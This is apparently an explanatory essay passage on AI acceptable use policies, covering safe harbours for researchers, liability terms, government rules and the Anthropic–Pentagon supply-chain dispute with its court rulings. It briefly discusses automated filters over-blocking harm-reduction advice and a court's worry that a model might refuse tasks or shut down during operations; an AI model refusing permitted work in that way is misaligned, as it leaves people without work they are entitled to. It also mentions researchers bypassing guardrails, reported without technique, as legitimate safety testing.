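The better a user disguises misuse, the more the developer needs to know about that user to detect it. If a phishing email looks innocent on its own, the developer has to examine the account's other activity, and most of the users it examines this way will have done nothing wrong.

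### Researchers and safe harbours

Researchers who test a model's safeguards try to make it do what the AUP prohibits. Automated systems may be unable to tell these researchers from real attackers, so the researchers risk losing their accounts. Klyman reports that Shayne Longpre and colleagues looked at seven major developers and found that none had a comprehensive exemption for research. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish or sue people who test a model in good faith.

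A ban may be a greater risk than a lawsuit. In 2024 the US Copyright Office said that bypassing a model's guardrails does not break the federal law against circumventing copyright protections, but a company can still close the account of someone who does it. Henderson and Lemley worry that the terms discourage honest researchers without hindering malicious users. They cite the Llama 3.2 licence, which bans intentional circumvention of safety measures and makes no exception for good-faith research.

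There has been little progress since then. The 2025 transparency index added an indicator on safe harbours, but it covers only whether a developer discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith evaluators. OpenAI met the indicator for an AI bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws, but Anthropic did not. Davidson and colleagues noticed that OpenAI required approval for national security uses but did not link directly to a way to apply. Anthropic and OpenAI still restrict unapproved tests of their safeguards, so independent researchers generally need permission from the company whose product they want to criticise.

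### Useful work caught by broad bans

Klyman argues that strict enforcement could also block valuable uses. One of his examples is the robotics company that might have breached Llama 2's ban on uses involving heavy machinery. Another is drug harm reduction, in which social services try to make drug use less dangerous rather than insisting that people stop. Five developers in his study (Anthropic, Character.AI, Google, Meta and OpenAI) restricted content related to illegal drugs, so an outreach service that used a model to write advice for people who use drugs might break their rules.

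How far this is true depends on the policy's wording. Character.AI banned content that "seeks to buy or sell illegal drugs", which would not ordinarily include advice on avoiding an overdose. The greater danger is probably an automated filter that blocks both drug dealing and safety advice because both mention drugs.

Klyman makes a similar argument about sex work. A sex worker might face less harassment by using a chatbot to answer clients, but bans on sexual content would rule this out. The bans would also stop sex workers from generating consensual images of themselves, which Klyman thinks could leave the market to images that other people make without consent.

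All of these examples are hypothetical. Klyman does not identify a robotics company, charity or sex worker that lost access, so the examples show what the rules could block rather than how often they do. He suggests that developers might choose not to enforce their policies in areas where the benefits are large. That would help users in the short term, but a charity would depend on an unwritten exception that the developer could withdraw without notice.

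## Who has the right to set the rules: law, courts and legitimacy

Developers can grant and withdraw exceptions like these because they write the rules. Klyman argues that they may lack the legitimacy to set those rules. Developers draft AUPs without input from users or outside partners, largely to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks rather than the risks to users. A corporate customer may be able to negotiate looser terms, but an individual cannot. No democratic process chose these companies to decide how people may use a general-purpose technology.

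Klyman thinks the market concentrates this power further. A few cloud companies have strong control over the computing that new developers need, and several of the largest developers were facing US antitrust suits when he wrote. He also expects developers to enforce their policies unevenly, as critics allege happens on social media, where marginalised groups have fewer resources to argue their case. He is arguing by analogy here, since he has no data on whom they punish.

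### Refusal, exit and consultation

The simplest answer is that companies can set the rules because sellers can choose what they sell and on what terms. *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (Gantt, 2026) opposes Anthropic's role in setting limits on military AI but accepts that the company has a legal right to set terms for its services. Some US lawyers argue that the Constitution protects this freedom. *Anthropic v. Department of War* (Berry, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a brief for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's design choices as expression. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (Özden, 2026) relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis*, in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to create wedding websites that conflicted with her beliefs. By the same logic, the government could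 not force a company to create a model that would carry out mass surveillance.

These arguments are strongest when a company refuses to build something. An AUP goes further because it limits what customers do with a model the company has agreed to supply. The freedom to refuse explains why a developer may have rules, but it does not give those rules wider authority over how society uses AI. That freedom is also less reassuring if buyers have no other supplier.

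People who object to one model's acceptable use policy can often switch to another, because policies differ and some open-weight models have none. Klyman accepts that models without a policy let more people decide what counts as acceptable. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, xAI quickly agreed to supply Grok without restrictions, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, and OpenAI announced its own deal within a day. But the Pentagon is an unusually powerful customer. Ordinary users can escape a particular ban by switching, but not a term that every major service imposes. Easy switching also makes a ban on dangerous uses less effective at preventing harm.

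Developers have also experimented with public input. Klyman describes a project that surveyed Americans on how language models should behave and used their answers to train an Anthropic model. This is the weakest of the three replies because the survey changed the model's behaviour policy rather than the rules for users, and respondents could not make the company keep the result. Developers now publish long documents on the values their models should have, such as Claude's Constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, but according to Lawfare, employees still write most of the text, with some outside consultation.

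### Who answers for the output

Klyman also objects that AUPs move responsibility from the company that builds a model to the people who use it. Meta's Llama licences require users to "indemnify and hold harmless Meta from and against any claim" by a third party related to their use or distribution of the model. If a small firm builds a chatbot on Llama and someone sues Meta over the chatbot's output, the firm may have to cover Meta's losses.

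Blaming the user can be fair when the user caused the harm deliberately. Klyman uses self-harm as an example of when it isn't fair. A developer can reasonably blame someone who uses a model to spread material that encourages self-harm, but not a vulnerable person who turns to the model for help.

OpenAI relied on its terms in one such case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 blame ChatGPT for his death. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that his misuse of the product had wholly or partly caused the harm. It cited terms that barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and prohibited self-harm uses and attempts to bypass safeguards. OpenAI was using its rules to defend itself rather than to control a user, which fits Klyman's account of why developers write them. But defendants usually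 raise every defence they have, and pleading a breach of terms does not establish that the breach excuses the company.

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this shift. It examines 21 documents that made up the consumer terms of six services (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat) as of November 2025. Two people read each service's terms and answered 59 questions, such as who is liable for outputs. They initially differed on 86 answers, about a quarter of the total, and a colleague with experience of legal terms helped them agree. This is a stronger check than Klyman's study had.

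All six services made users solely responsible for ensuring that both their inputs and the model's outputs complied with the rules, and could suspend users or terminate their accounts for violations. None explained how users could control the outputs. Pandit and colleagues argue that ensuring compliance is impossible for users. The output depends on a model the company trained and on hidden instructions the company adds to each prompt. If the output breaks a rule, the user can only reword the request and try again.

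The benefits are more one-sided in practice than in theory. The terms gave users rights over their outputs, but every service except DeepSeek barred them from using those outputs to train other models. Five of the six providers could train their own models on users' conversations unless the user opted out, and Gemini's terms did not address this.

Pandit and colleagues judge these terms against the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive. Under the directive, a term the consumer could not negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The researchers find several terms potentially unfair, including those that let providers change a service without notice. They consider DeepSeek's clause applying only Chinese law unfair outright because it would deprive European consumers of their own legal protections.

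No court made these findings, and the researchers acknowledge that broad warranty disclaimers are probably common outside AI too. Their point about control is still persuasive, especially when a user asks an innocent question and gets an unlawful answer. It is much weaker when a user repeatedly asks for abusive images, although the company may still share the blame if it could have blocked them.

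### What governments require of AUPs

Governments have taken very different approaches to acceptable use policies. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to include them in the technical documentation they keep for regulators (Annex XI) and in the information they give to companies that build on their models (Annex XII). (Klyman cites these annexes by their draft numbers, IXa and IXb.) These duties have applied since August 2025, but free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

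In the United States, leading developers made voluntary commitments in 2023 to report publicly on appropriate and inappropriate uses of their models. Klyman notes that neither these commitments nor the AI Act requires a developer to ban particular uses or enforce its acceptable use policy. Disclosure helps a business that must comply with a policy, but it gives users no say in what the policy contains.

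China prescribes much more. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to act against users who engage in illegal activities, for example by warning them, limiting functions or suspending the service. Guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks that developers must address, including subversion of state power and false and harmful information. A national standard based on this guidance took effect in November 2025.

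In 2024 Baidu and DeepSeek both banned content "overthrowing the socialist system" or damaging the honour and interests of the state, wording that Klyman traces to the Chinese government's requirements. "Self-regulation" describes such clauses poorly, because the state has chosen much of their content, even though the company writes them into its contract. Users have no more say than they would under a purely private rule.

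### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

In its dispute with Anthropic, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, was a customer that wanted to decide for itself which lawful uses to allow. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. By January 2026 this policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not technically enforce these bans or directly see how the military used the model.

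In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

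The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws: section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers from sensitive national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts.

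In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation and the wider bans in March, then ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a system, which Lin read as covering covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. The government did not dispute evidence that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it, but argued that it could no longer trust the company. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The evidence included an email that the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

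By contrast, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, left the designation under the 2018 Act in place. It declined to suspend the designation on 8 April, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one in cases 26-1049 and 26-1162. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the department "had ample support" for finding a security risk that the Act covers. The court also rejected the retaliation claim. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority opinion, by Judge Gregory Katsas, raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

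Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* over whether Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the case summary by Krumins and Ligon (2026).

The two rulings apply different statutes and differ on what makes a supplier dangerous. Lin looked for a reason to suspect deliberate sabotage and found none. The D.C. Circuit majority was willing to treat the restrictions themselves as a risk to operations. That concern fits a model's behavior better than a contract, because a clause cannot make software stop working, but a model could refuse a task because of its training. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried at the hearing that the model was "still unpredictable". Lin's answer is that this is equally true of other companies' models. The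 distinction between contract terms and model behavior also creates a difficulty for Özden, whose argument depends on the Pentagon's demand requiring new models and not just the removal of two clauses.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he skipped the notice Congress required. The petition was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until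 a court decides otherwise, the designation under the 2018 Act stands and the one under section 3252 does not.

The case is only indirectly about public AUPs. The military had separate terms from ordinary customers, and both sides could negotiate or walk away, so Klyman's complaint about powerless individuals does not apply. The courts had to decide how the government could respond to a supplier that insisted on its terms, not whether those terms would bind a user who broke them. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The dispute does affect which restrictions a developer can afford to keep. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

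### Who should decide military uses

The Pentagon argues that elected officials should decide what the military may do. Lawfare reports that Michael called Anthropic's position "undemocratic", arguing that Congress passes laws, agencies follow them, and a company should not add its own policies. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses.

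Anthropic replied that it never claimed authority over military operations. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company based the restrictions on its knowledge of how its models fail, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

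A supplier's veto is easier to defend when it rests on reliability, because the developer may know more than the buyer about what its model cannot do. That argument gives less support to the surveillance ban. Whether the government should watch its citizens more closely is a political question, and Anthropic has no special standing to answer it.

But a demand for "all lawful uses" can leave decisions to the department where Congress has not legislated. In the contract language that OpenAI published, for example, the limits on autonomous weapons apply only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and Lawfare points out that Hegseth can rewrite the policy. Voters can at least hold a president responsible for such a change, which they cannot do with a company's board.

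Gantt agrees with both of Anthropic's bans but thinks they belong in public law. New management could quietly drop them, and the company probably cannot check whether the military obeys them in classified settings. He also worries that private limits reduce the pressure for legislation. In the 1970s, public exposure of domestic spying by the CIA and FBI led to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. He argues that fewer people would have demanded a law if the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's terms.

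That last claim is speculative, and the dispute is partly evidence against it, since Anthropic's insistence on the bans drew public attention to the issue. Rozenshtein's *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026) also argues that legislation should replace ad hoc bargaining. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) examines proposals on military AI that members of Congress introduced that year. A statute could bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model, whereas Anthropic's bans stopped applying wherever the military switched to a supplier without them.
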